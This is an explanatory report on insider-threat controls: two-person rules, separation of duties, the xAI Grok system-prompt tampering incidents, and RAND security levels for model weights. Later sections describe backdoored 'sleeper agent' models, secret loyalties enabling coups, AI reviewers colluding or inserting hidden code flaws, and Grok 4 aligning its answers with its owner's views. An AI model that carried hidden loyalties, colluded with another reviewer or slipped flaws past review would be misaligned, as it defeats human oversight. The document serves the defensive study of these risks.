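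Three years after Snowden's disclosures, the NSA had not completed all the security measures it had planned in response. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) audited seven of the 40 measures. According to SC Magazine, one of the seven was two-person access control over data centres and machine rooms. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA had fully or partly carried out four of the seven: two-person access control, a count of administrators, a new model for their work and two-stage authentication.

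The auditors still concluded that the programme "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats", according to Federal Times. The NSA had no detailed plan for finishing the programme and did not consistently secure its server racks, Government Executive (2017) reports. Requiring two people to enter a room is a weaker safeguard if the racks inside are open. Packet Storm adds that the agency lacked guidance on managing keys.

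In 2018 the NSA's inspector general also found that the agency had not implemented plans for multi-person access control at data centres and equipment rooms, according to The Daily Beast. Defense One (2019) reported the same weakness a year later, six years after Alexander had announced the rule.

The measure the auditors checked was also narrower than Alexander's promise that no administrator would access or move key information without another administrator present, because it covers only physical access to rooms. Controlling who enters the server room does not stop someone with a powerful account from copying files at a desk elsewhere. Software that tracks what administrators do could help, but the NSA had not fully deployed it by 2016. Infowarrior's *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says*, a copy of a New York Times story, reports that the NSA's spokeswoman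 stressed how hard it is to improve security in such complex systems while the agency carries on working.

The NSA does not seem to have published what the rule cost. For a rough idea, suppose that 1,000 administrators each spend a quarter of their time on work that needs a witness. The witnessing alone would take the time of 250 full-time administrators, all skilled enough to follow the work.

Watching an administrator is also harder than watching a missile officer. Launch crews follow fixed checklists in a few dozen centres, so a departure from procedure is easy to see. Administrators improvise, and a colleague watching one type a long command to repair a database may not know whether it also copies the database somewhere else. The Air Force's standard requires each person to be able to detect a wrong act, so a colleague who could not tell would not count as the second person.

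### What a second approver is worth

If each employee independently has a 1% chance of being compromised (again an invented number), the chance that both approvers in a fixed pair are compromised is 0.01%. That is a hundredth of the risk with a single approver.

Few organisations rely on a fixed pair, because people fall ill and go on holiday. More often, any two people on an approved list can sign. If the list has 50 names and each person independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that nobody is compromised is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, and the chance that exactly one person is compromised is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99^49, or 30.6%. That leaves an 8.9% chance that at least two are.

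| People who can approve | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The middle column shows the risk if one signature is enough, and the right-hand column shows the risk if two are required. In a pool of 50, requiring a second signature cuts the risk from 39.5% to 8.9%, a factor of about four, which is far less than a factor of 100. Cutting the pool from 50 people to 10 then reduces the risk by a further factor of about 21. In a pool as big as the NSA's 1,000 administrators, about ten people would be compromised on average, and at least two almost certainly would be.

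The table is pessimistic in that two compromised people in a pool of 50 may not know about each other, and each would take a serious risk by asking around. But a foreign intelligence service that recruited both can introduce them.

This is why it matters who chooses the second approver. Suppose exactly two of the 50 are compromised and know each other. If an insider can pick who countersigns, they will pick their accomplice, and the rule fails every time. If a computer picks at random from the other 49, the accomplice comes up about 2% of the time, and otherwise an honest colleague sees the request. The computer must also record withdrawn requests, because an insider who could cancel and resubmit unnoticed would have an even chance of drawing the accomplice within 34 attempts.

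By these numbers, a small pool of eligible people and unpredictable pairing matter as much as the second signature. Both are easy to neglect, because a company can truthfully tell an auditor that it requires two approvals for an action such as copying model weights without mentioning that any two of 600 engineers can give them.

### Three of five, and other combinations

The general version of the rule is k-of-n approval, in which any k people from a group of n must agree. A fixed pair is two of two. A larger k makes collusion harder, and an n well above k makes it less likely that absences will stop work.

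Cryptographers can enforce such a rule without relying on a guard or a computer's permission settings. Adi Shamir published the method in 1979 in *How to Share a Secret*. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, choosing the slope at random. If the slope is 3, the line passes through 10 at position one, 13 at position two and 16 at position three, and each person gets one of those points. Any two points determine the line, so two people can trace it back to the axis and read off 7. One point alone is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere.

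A scheme that requires three people uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a scheme that requires k people uses a curve of degree k − 1. Practical systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that k − 1 people who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. With ordinary whole numbers, a single share could reveal a little, such as that the secret is probably smaller than the share.

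The secret is usually a key to something else. Once k people combine their shares, the whole key exists on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can keep a copy. Newer methods avoid this by letting k people jointly produce a signature without ever assembling the key. None of these methods helps the k people judge whether the action they are approving is a good idea.

The drawback of all such schemes is that they delay and block action. As an example, each person might again have a 1% chance of being compromised, and also be unavailable 10% of the time.

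| Rule | Chance that enough people are compromised to approve | Chance that too few people are available | Refusals needed to block an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pair | 0.01% | 19% | 1 |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 2.8% | 2 |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 3 |
| Any 2 of 10 | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 9 |
| Any 3 of 50 | 1.4% | under 0.01% | 48 |

A fixed pair is unavailable almost a fifth of the time, and either member can block any action by refusing or by losing a key. Requiring any three of five people does better on every measure here, though it takes up three people's time. Requiring any three of 50 people protects less well than requiring any two of 10, even though it needs one more signature.

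Nuclear planners have long faced this trade-off. The Department of Defense handbook mentions what insiders call the "always/never" rule, meaning that weapons must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. Each extra approval makes an unauthorised launch less likely but makes an authorised one more likely to fail. The missile force handles this partly by making a launch easier to stop than to start. A launch takes two officers with valid codes, but a single other launch centre can block the command. Requiring two signatures to shut down something dangerous would apply the two-person rule backwards. The 30-minute timer is another compromise. It delays a lone centre's command without forbidding it, presumably because the other centres might have been destroyed.

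### When one event corrupts both people

The arithmetic so far leaves out common-cause compromise, which greatly raises the chance that both people are compromised even when it is a small part of each person's risk. Suppose that each person in a fixed pair still has a 1% chance of being compromised, but a tenth of that risk comes from events that affect both at once, such as an order from a shared boss. The chance that a single event compromises both is then 0.1%, and the chance that separate events do is about 0.008% (0.9% of 0.9%). The total is about 0.108%, roughly 11 times the 0.01% expected if the two risks were independent.

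If the same events would corrupt all three people, adding a third signature would reduce the risk only from 0.108% to 0.100%, compared with a 100-fold reduction if the people were independent. Reliability engineers face the same problem when backup pumps share a basement that floods.

The clearest example is the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, in which thieves took £26 million. Bunn and Sagan (2014) describe it in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a collection of security failures written for managers of nuclear sites. Two managers had to work together to open the vault, so the thieves went to both managers' homes dressed as policemen, took their families hostage and forced them to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager, Chris Ward, with being a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. No background check would have prevented this, since the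 managers were trying to protect their families.

Unpredictable pairing might have stopped the gang, which had to know in advance which two families to seize. If the bank had chosen the two keyholders from a dozen candidates on the morning they were needed, the gang would have had to guess which two or hold all dozen families.

A shared grievance can have the same effect as a shared threat. In June 1984 the Indian government sent forces into the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh site, to remove armed separatists. Officials suggested moving the Sikh guards of Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, to the outer perimeter of the compound. She refused, saying this would make a nonsense of claiming to be secular. In October two of the guards, a long-standing favourite and a newcomer, conspired and shot her dead. The raid had angered both, even though they were separate people on an organisation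 chart. Preventing this can be awkward, because avoiding common causes may mean sorting staff by religion or nationality, which is unjust to nearly all of them.

About 10% of the crimes in a database that Bunn and Sagan cite, which covers guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, involved several insiders. They also describe a 1998 attempt by a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold such material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

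Fraud investigators see far more of it. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people cheating the organisations they worked for. Its respondents investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
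| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Nearly half of the cases (49%) involved more than one person, as did 54% of those in technology companies. The accomplices were often outsiders. The median loss was $372,000 for schemes with a customer, $240,000 for those with a vendor, and $200,000 for those with another employee.

The true share of fraud that is collusive may not be half, because ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated in the period, and big schemes may need more people. The figures also exclude undetected fraud. The larger losses in collusive cases do not prove that collusion caused the extra damage. ACFE suggests that groups get round controls more easily, which is plausible, but seniority may also account for some of the gap, since executives and owners stole a median of $475,000, against $52,000 for ordinary employees.

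Even so, either figure is hard to reconcile with independent corruption. If two people each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, then among pairs with at least one compromised member, both would be compromised only 0.5% of the time. The comparison is crude, because large organisations contain many possible pairs, but 10% and 49% are so much higher that something other than chance must explain them. The obvious explanation is that corrupt people recruit others.

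### The missile officers who shared answers

The missile force's strict rules did not stop its officers from colluding to cheat on exams. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency exam. Investigators looking into illegal drugs had discovered that an officer had texted the answers to colleagues. The Air Force first said that 34 officers had cheated or known about it. By the end of the month it had suspended 92, around half of the launch officers on the base. In March it removed nine commanders, and the officer in charge of the missile wing resigned.

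Most of the officers probably didn't need to cheat to reach the 90% pass mark, but many believed they needed perfect scores to get promoted. The Air Force said the cheating had not endangered the weapons, and no evidence has emerged that anyone tried to misuse one.

The cheating at Malmstrom damaged two things the two-person rule depends on, competence and willingness to report, though the rule itself did not fail. An officer who got test answers from colleagues may not recognise a wrong act by a crewmate. Dozens of carefully screened people knew that colleagues were breaking the rules, yet the Air Force found out from an unrelated drugs case. Each officer who had cheated also had a reason to keep quiet about other officers' misconduct. At Malmstrom, an unhealthy promotion system produced a common-cause compromise without any foreign spy.

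Bunn and Sagan describe a similar case at Y-12, a site in Tennessee where the US government stores weapons-grade uranium. The contractor that guarded it, Wackenhut, received $2.2 million in bonuses for outstanding results in mock attacks. In 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general found that for years Wackenhut's managers had told the guards, up to three weeks ahead, which buildings the attackers would target and how many there would be. Some guards had also reportedly disabled the sensors on their laser-tag gear so they would never be scored as shot. Managers and guards wanted the same bonus, so adding more guards who shared it would not have prevented the cheating.

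### How more guards can mean less security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued more broadly in his 2004 paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding security guards can make a system less safe, even though engineers often add backups to make systems safer.

One reason is that each new guard is another potential insider. In the database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts from guarded facilities. An extra guard makes theft harder if the thief also needs that guard's agreement, but easier if the guard can open the door alone, because the thief then has one more person to try to bribe. If each guard has a 1% chance of being compromised, as before, doubling a force of ten guards who can each open the door raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 9.6% to 18.2%.

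People may also make less effort when they believe that someone else is checking. Suppose an honest reviewer working alone would catch 90% of bad requests, but when there are two reviewers, each relaxes and catches only 60%. Even if their mistakes are independent, the pair will miss 16% of bad requests (40% of 40%), compared with 10% for the single reviewer. These numbers are invented too, but the behaviour is real. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, investigators in San Diego and Washington both knew about his emails to a foreign extremist. Neither office was monitoring the emails, and each believed that the other was.

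Sagan also worries that managers who believe they have several layers of protection may become overconfident and take more risks. Bunn and Sagan found misplaced confidence in individual layers too. At a Russian nuclear institute, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work in a neighbouring building triggered it, so any insider would have known which day to steal material. They also cite a study of 120 types of tamper-indicating seal, which found that every type could be defeated, in about five minutes on average, without inspectors noticing during their usual checks. The missile force also relies on seals, although its crews work in pairs to install them and to inspect them at each change of shift.

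This is a reason to ask what each added person makes harder and whether they would notice anything the first person missed, though it is not an argument for having only one guard.

### The case for keeping the rule

Defenders of the two-person rule can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the rule forces a lone insider to recruit someone, which is dangerous for the insider. Snowden could decide in private. Under a working two-person rule, he would have had to ask another administrator of similar rank for help, and that person might have reported him to security. Many people who would steal alone would never ask a colleague to join them.

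The risk that an insider will recruit an accomplice depends on how colleagues react. Suppose an insider approaches one colleague after another, and each has a 5% chance of agreeing, a 50% chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise refuses and keeps quiet. The insider has a 9% chance of finding an accomplice before being reported. If the chance of each colleague reporting is only 10%, the insider succeeds a third of the time. An insider is therefore almost four times as likely to get around the same two-person rule in an organisation where colleagues rarely report such approaches.

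Some evidence suggests that colleagues do speak up. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, almost three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The survey cannot show how many other employees knew and said nothing. A great many people at Malmstrom knew and said nothing, and an AI developer whose staff have become afraid to raise concerns should expect something closer to that silence than to the reporting in the survey.

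The reply's one real gap is that an insider may be able to get help without recruiting anyone. The Google employee who allegedly scanned Ding's badge may have known nothing about the stolen files. Similarly, a busy administrator who countersigns whatever a trusted friend sends is not conspiring and has nothing to report.

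## Unauthorised changes to xAI's Grok and the separation of duties

A second approver is of little use if they do not read what they approve. This may have happened in February 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when an employee added a line to the instructions for its chatbot, Grok. In May xAI reported another unauthorised change, and this time it said somebody had bypassed the review process.

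Both changes were to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation with a model. The prompt might set the model's tone, list the tools it can use or rule out certain topics. The model processes these instructions along with each user's question, so one added sentence can change the answers everyone receives within minutes. One person with the right permission can make such an edit, whereas training a new behaviour into a large model takes computing power and usually a team.

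### The February and May incidents

On 23 February 2025, users of X, the social network where Grok answers posts, found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Reason (2025) describes a reply in which Grok named Musk as a "notable contender" for the biggest source of disinformation on X. A setting that displays the model's reasoning also showed the instruction.

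In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder and its head of engineering, confirmed that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

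eWeek adds that, by Babuschkin's account, the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the change would help, and that xAI's code reviewers had missed it. This is hard to square with an employee who asked nobody. Perhaps a reviewer approved the line without reading it carefully, or perhaps xAI's reviewers looked at such changes only after release. Either way, users did the reviewers' job for them.

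The reported motive is also unusual for a compromised insider, since this employee apparently wanted to spare the company embarrassment. Screening for debts or foreign contacts would not identify someone with that motive.

xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reproduces part of the statement. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that for several hours, people who asked about unrelated subjects received replies about the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and about a chant from the struggle against apartheid.

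Grok also produced a reply doubting that the Nazis killed six million Jews. xAI attributed this reply to the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying, "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." xAI did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code; add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review; and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. Of these measures, only the extra checks would prevent an unauthorised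 change, while publication and monitoring can at best shorten the time it stays live.

### How the promises held up in July

On 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that fed into Grok's replies on X, and the change brought discarded instructions back into use, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok then produced replies that praised Hitler and used the name "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

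xAI did not blame a rogue employee this time, so the promise to stop unauthorised edits may have held. But a reviewer who checked only the file containing the prompt could have missed the problem, because the change was in the code that assembled the instructions. Publication did not help much either. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that the text xAI blamed, which included the phrase "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. xAI was uploading prompts by hand, and Willison recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. As for monitoring, 16 hours is a long time for a team that is supposed to be watching around the clock, if xAI had set it up by then.

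xAI kept publishing. By November 2025 its repository included prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the bot on X, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which found no such openness at the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. A public prompt lets outsiders criticise what a company says it is running. They still need some way to confirm that it is the one in use.

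### Where separation of duties comes from

Separation of duties means that different people write, approve, deploy and log a change, and that whoever makes the change cannot edit the log. Accountants used the principle long before computers existed. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought it into computer security in a 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that businesses care more about preventing false entries than about controlling who can read secrets, which was the focus of military rules.

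One of their examples is a purchase, which involves authorising the order, recording that the goods arrived, recording the invoice and authorising payment. An employee who could do all four tasks could pay an invented company for goods that never existed, so dividing the tasks among four people means that this fraud requires a conspiracy.

Clark and Wilson turned this into rules for a computer system. Users can change important data only through approved programs. The system keeps a list of which person may run which program on which data, and whoever draws up the list must respect separation of duties. Every program adds an entry to a log that nobody can overwrite. A person with the power to certify a program or change the list may not also run the program, because they could then grant themselves whatever permission they lacked.

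That October, the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the next year, co-sponsored a workshop in response to the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

The modern reference is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, or SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards. Its control on separation of duties includes ensuring that staff who administer access permissions do not also administer audit records. Another control, dual authorisation, requires two people to approve and implement a change, both with the skill to judge whether it is correct and both accountable for it. Options for protecting logs include storing them on a physically separate system, writing them to media that nobody can erase, and requiring two people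 to delete anything.

NIST acknowledges that separation of duties reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion", and it suggests rotating the people who give approvals so that they have less chance to collude. It also lets each organisation decide which components need dual authorisation, so a developer could apply the control to its payroll and model code but leave out the system prompt.

### Following one change through a sound process

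Suppose an xAI employee wants to add the February line under a process built on these rules.

- The employee submits the proposed text and a reason, and has no power to approve it.
- Software runs the old and new prompts on the same few thousand questions, away from the public system, and lists the answers that changed. Questions about Musk and misinformation would stand out.
- A computer picks a reviewer at random from a small group. The reviewer reads the text and the changed answers, then signs a digital fingerprint of the complete instructions, a short code that would differ if anyone altered a single letter.
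- Another team runs the deployment system, which assembles the instructions exactly as the model will receive them and refuses to release them unless the fingerprint matches. This step would probably have caught July's discarded instructions.
- The system records the release in a log that security staff keep on separate machines, and publishes the text at the same moment.
- A monitor compares the live instructions with the log every few minutes, and restores the last approved version if they differ.

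Any engineer on duty should be able to restore the previous version without a second person's approval, for the same reason that a single launch centre can block a missile launch.

| Who is corrupt | What they try | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Submits the February line openly | An attentive reviewer rejects it |
| Writer | Hides the same effect in harmless-looking wording | The list of changed answers may expose it, if the test questions cover the subject |
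| Reviewer | Approves a bad change | Nothing, until somebody else submits one |
| Writer and reviewer | Agree to pass the line | It reaches users, but the log names both people and outsiders can read the text |
| Deployment administrator | Releases text that nobody approved | The monitor reverses it within minutes, unless the administrator also controls the monitor |
| Log keeper | Deletes an entry | This hides a change but cannot make one, and published copies survive |
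| Chief executive | Orders all of them to cooperate | Every check inside the company may fail |

The May incident most resembles the deployment administrator's attack, since "circumvented" suggests that someone could change the live prompt by a route that avoided review. Closing such routes takes most of the effort. Once a company has closed them, the two-person rule suits system prompts better than it suited the NSA's administrators, because a prompt is short and written in ordinary language, so a colleague can read it in a few minutes.

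### When the order comes from the top

Nobody has produced public evidence that Musk ordered either change. Platformer notes that people have long asked whether Musk or his lieutenants meddle with Grok's answers for political reasons. Musk does work on the prompt himself. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a post in which he described spending several hours trying to fix Grok's political extremes with the system prompt.

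A company's owner may edit its product, so calling a change "unauthorised" means only that the people in charge had not agreed to it. In July, xAI itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). That instruction was milder than the February one, but both steered Grok away from certain sources. If a senior executive had approved the February instruction, a process based entirely on permission would have allowed it.

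Separation of duties forces an executive to involve more people, each of whom learns about the order and might refuse, resign or tell someone. NIST's catalogue also allows for an audited override, which lets a named person bypass the controls in defined emergencies while the system records it. A developer could give its chief executive such an override and send every record to the board. The executive must not be able to switch off the recording, so Clark and Wilson's rule about who can change the list of permissions has to apply to the executive too.

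### Secret loyalties

A system prompt is fairly easy to inspect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, are more concerned about secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person while appearing to behave normally. The loyalty would be in the model's weights, where nobody can simply read it, and would survive any change to the prompt.

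A person who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of people who can refuse, such as soldiers and officials. The report argues that if AI systems take over their work, no one is left to refuse, and the outcome depends on whom the systems obey. The leaders of an AI developer are well placed to decide that in secret, because they control the training and, as AI does more of the research, fewer employees need to know what a training run is for. A model with a secret loyalty could also pass it on to a successor it helps to train. In one of the report's scenarios, military robots pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the armed forces deploy them.

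Much depends on whether AI becomes capable enough to replace all those people, which is a forecast. It is easier to test whether somebody can hide a behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This behaviour was narrow, with a simple trigger, and very different from lasting loyalty to a person, but the result suggests that an ordinary safety process would not reliably remove a behaviour that someone had planted on purpose.

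Grok 4 showed a milder, open version of the problem. When asked for its opinion on some subjects, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. According to Willison (2025), xAI explained that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for the company's. Nothing suggests that xAI intended this. The company responded by adding a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. This probably left the tendency in the model's weights.

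Davidson and colleagues propose that developers add rules against helping with coups to the documents that define how their models should behave. Models that do AI research should refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Auditors should examine the finished model, its training data and the code that trained it. Developers should tell outsiders how they use their computing power and give several independent parties access to their best systems, so that no small group has them to itself. They also call for information security that protects against senior executives, which is rare in companies because the head of security normally works for those executives.

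In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data. This is encouraging for an auditor with full access, though the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody was destroying evidence. An executive who had planted a hidden loyalty in a model would have a strong incentive to restrict the auditor to the access that the failed team had.

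Records of computing power can help here, since a secret training run uses chips that somebody has to account for. But planting a narrow behaviour in an existing model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch, so the run could be hard to pick out among a large developer's many small experiments. The records would need to link each run to its data, its code and the person who approved it.

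### Would an internal auditor help?

Internal auditors are a company's own staff or contractors who check its controls and report directly to the board rather than to the managers they examine. Banks and listed companies routinely have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes them for AI developers too. It notes that existing outside checks mostly cover particular model capabilities or security certificates, and reports little evidence that anyone was checking the organisation as a whole.

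Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Control over system prompts would mostly fall under system audits, which check access permissions and logs. Executive overrides fall under governance audits, which they rate as the cheapest kind and the slowest to go out of date. An auditor could compare every live prompt from the past year with its approval record, or try to change a prompt without review and see whether anything prevents it. If someone had run the second test at xAI after February, it might have exposed the route used in May.

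Internal auditors can also see more than outside ones, because the company worries less about leaks. They may even help whistleblowers, because California's SB 53 would probably protect disclosures to an in-house auditor whose job covers catastrophic risks, but might not protect disclosures to a contractor's staff. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, an arrangement that would leave employees with someone they can lawfully tell.

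Whether an auditor can check a chief executive depends on the board. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Schuett that real independence will be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. A founder who controls enough votes can replace the directors who receive the auditor's reports. The board can reduce this problem by giving only its independent members the power to hire, pay and dismiss the chief audit executive, and by letting the auditor report to a regulator if the board does nothing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk controls and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but this does not make that body independent of the founder.

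### Can an AI be the second person?

AI now writes most of the code at leading developers, far more than their engineers can read closely. The obvious response is to have a model review the changes, and sometimes this will be the same model that wrote them.

Under NIST's wording, a model's approval would not count towards dual authorisation, which requires two qualified and accountable individuals. A model may well be qualified, often more so than an engineer who would only skim the change, but it is not accountable because nobody can discipline or prosecute it. NIST does accept automated review for the release of information, provided that the organisation allows only approved review functions.

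The reviewer's lack of independence is a bigger problem than the wording. A fresh copy of a model can catch slips that the first copy made, but it is much less useful against faults that come from the weights, which both copies share. This leaves the review open to common-cause compromise. If somebody had given the model a secret loyalty, the author and the reviewer would both have it. An insider who found wording that tricks the model into approving a bad change could use it on every copy.

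Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues studied a version of this in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write code while trying to slip in hidden flaws, and tested ways to catch it. In one, a weaker model that they trusted checked the code and passed the most suspicious samples to people. In another, a second copy of GPT-4 did the checking. Because the two copies might collude, they mixed in code with flaws they already knew about, so that a colluding reviewer would have to either report those flaws or give itself away. A developer could test its own reviewer this way every week. Using a different company's model would also make the review more independent, although models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, and few developers would want to show a rival their code.

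One advantage of AI review over human review is that criminals cannot coerce the reviewer by threatening its family, and a chief executive cannot threaten to fire it. But the executive can have somebody rewrite the reviewer's system prompt, and anyone who can edit that prompt can get any change approved. A developer that relies on AI review should therefore still require two people to approve changes to the reviewer's prompt, the list of approvers and the log settings. These are short and rarely change, so people have time to read them.

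## Security levels for model weights and what they require against insiders

A developer cannot take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. Whoever has the copy can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Most discussion of how to prevent such theft uses a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND.

RAND researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one more class of attacker than the level below.

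| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures that restrain insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limited permissions for each role, and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Access for relevant staff only, and logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Caps on the number of people with access, screening every six months, two approvers for sensitive code |
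| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | Weights that stay encrypted in use, hardware limits on output, closer vetting |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | An isolated network, nobody alone with the system, physical protection for staff |

The largest increase in protection against insiders is from SL2 to SL3. RAND states that SL2 does not cover insider threats and calls them one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. At SL2, the "relevant staff" with access to the weights can include the whole development team.

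The scale has two limits. It covers only the theft of weights, so it doesn't address a tester who deletes a bad result, and a developer could reach SL5 while sending its auditor false records. It also relies on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including two specialists in insider threats, and opinions varied much more on attacks through people than on ordinary hacking.

### Attacks that work through people

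Five of the 38 attacks RAND lists work mainly by influencing people. An attacker can bribe or persuade an employee, extort one, or have a trained agent apply for a job. The other two target the whole organisation. An investor might use its financial leverage over a company to arrange a partnership that gives another institution access, or the company's own executives might agree to provide access in secret.

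RAND notes that a recruiter can lie about who they are. An employee who would never help a foreign government might help someone who claims to be campaigning for more openness at AI companies or for slower progress. The recruiter can choose the story that fits the employee's beliefs. The lie also makes recruitment safer for the recruiter, because an employee who reports the approach will describe a campaigner.

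Extortion can begin when someone offers an employee $1,000 to copy a file that seems unimportant, then threatens to expose the employee unless they copy something else. Planting an agent takes longer, but RAND points out that an intelligence service need not train anyone for a particular company. Many employers look for the same qualifications, so the service can use people it trained years earlier.

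Two-person approval does not protect against the last two attacks, because the approvals are genuine. RAND recommends countermeasures only at SL4, where the company should vet its investors and tell employees how to report suspicious access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved. On reporting, the security levels and whistleblower protection support each other.

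### Fewer people, and less for each to take

At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people make copies of the weights. Up to 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them through a connection that limits what comes out. The caps make it less likely that two corrupt people could approve each other's requests. Each copy also needs several approvals, including one from a senior executive such as the head of information security. Changes to sensitive code need two approvers, and RAND stresses that nobody should be able to bypass this, for example with a button that forces a change through.

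Everyone else should use an interface that makes copying hard. It needs careful design, because even with a function that returns a single weight, an engineer could rebuild the model by calling it billions of times.

A different kind of defence limits how much data insiders can take out. RAND suggests, for example, letting researchers run any code they like but take out only 1 gigabyte each per month. Suppose the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and a thief compresses them to a quarter of that size, which reduces the model's quality somewhat. One researcher would need about 21 years to remove the compressed copy. Ten working together would need about two years, and 50 would need five months.

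A two-person rule fails completely once both people are corrupt, but a limit on output weakens gradually as more people conspire. RAND's stricter version caps everyone's combined output at less than 1% of the weights a year, so extracting the compressed copy would take at least 25 years however many people conspired. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

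### Keeping the weights encrypted in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an administrator could copy them then. SL4 calls for confidential computing, which uses hardware to prevent this copying.

A sealed part of the chip generates an encryption key and never releases it. Only that part can decrypt the weights, and it runs only code that the company has reviewed and signed. The code uses the weights to answer a query and sends out only the answer. An administrator with full control of the rest of the machine would see only encrypted data.

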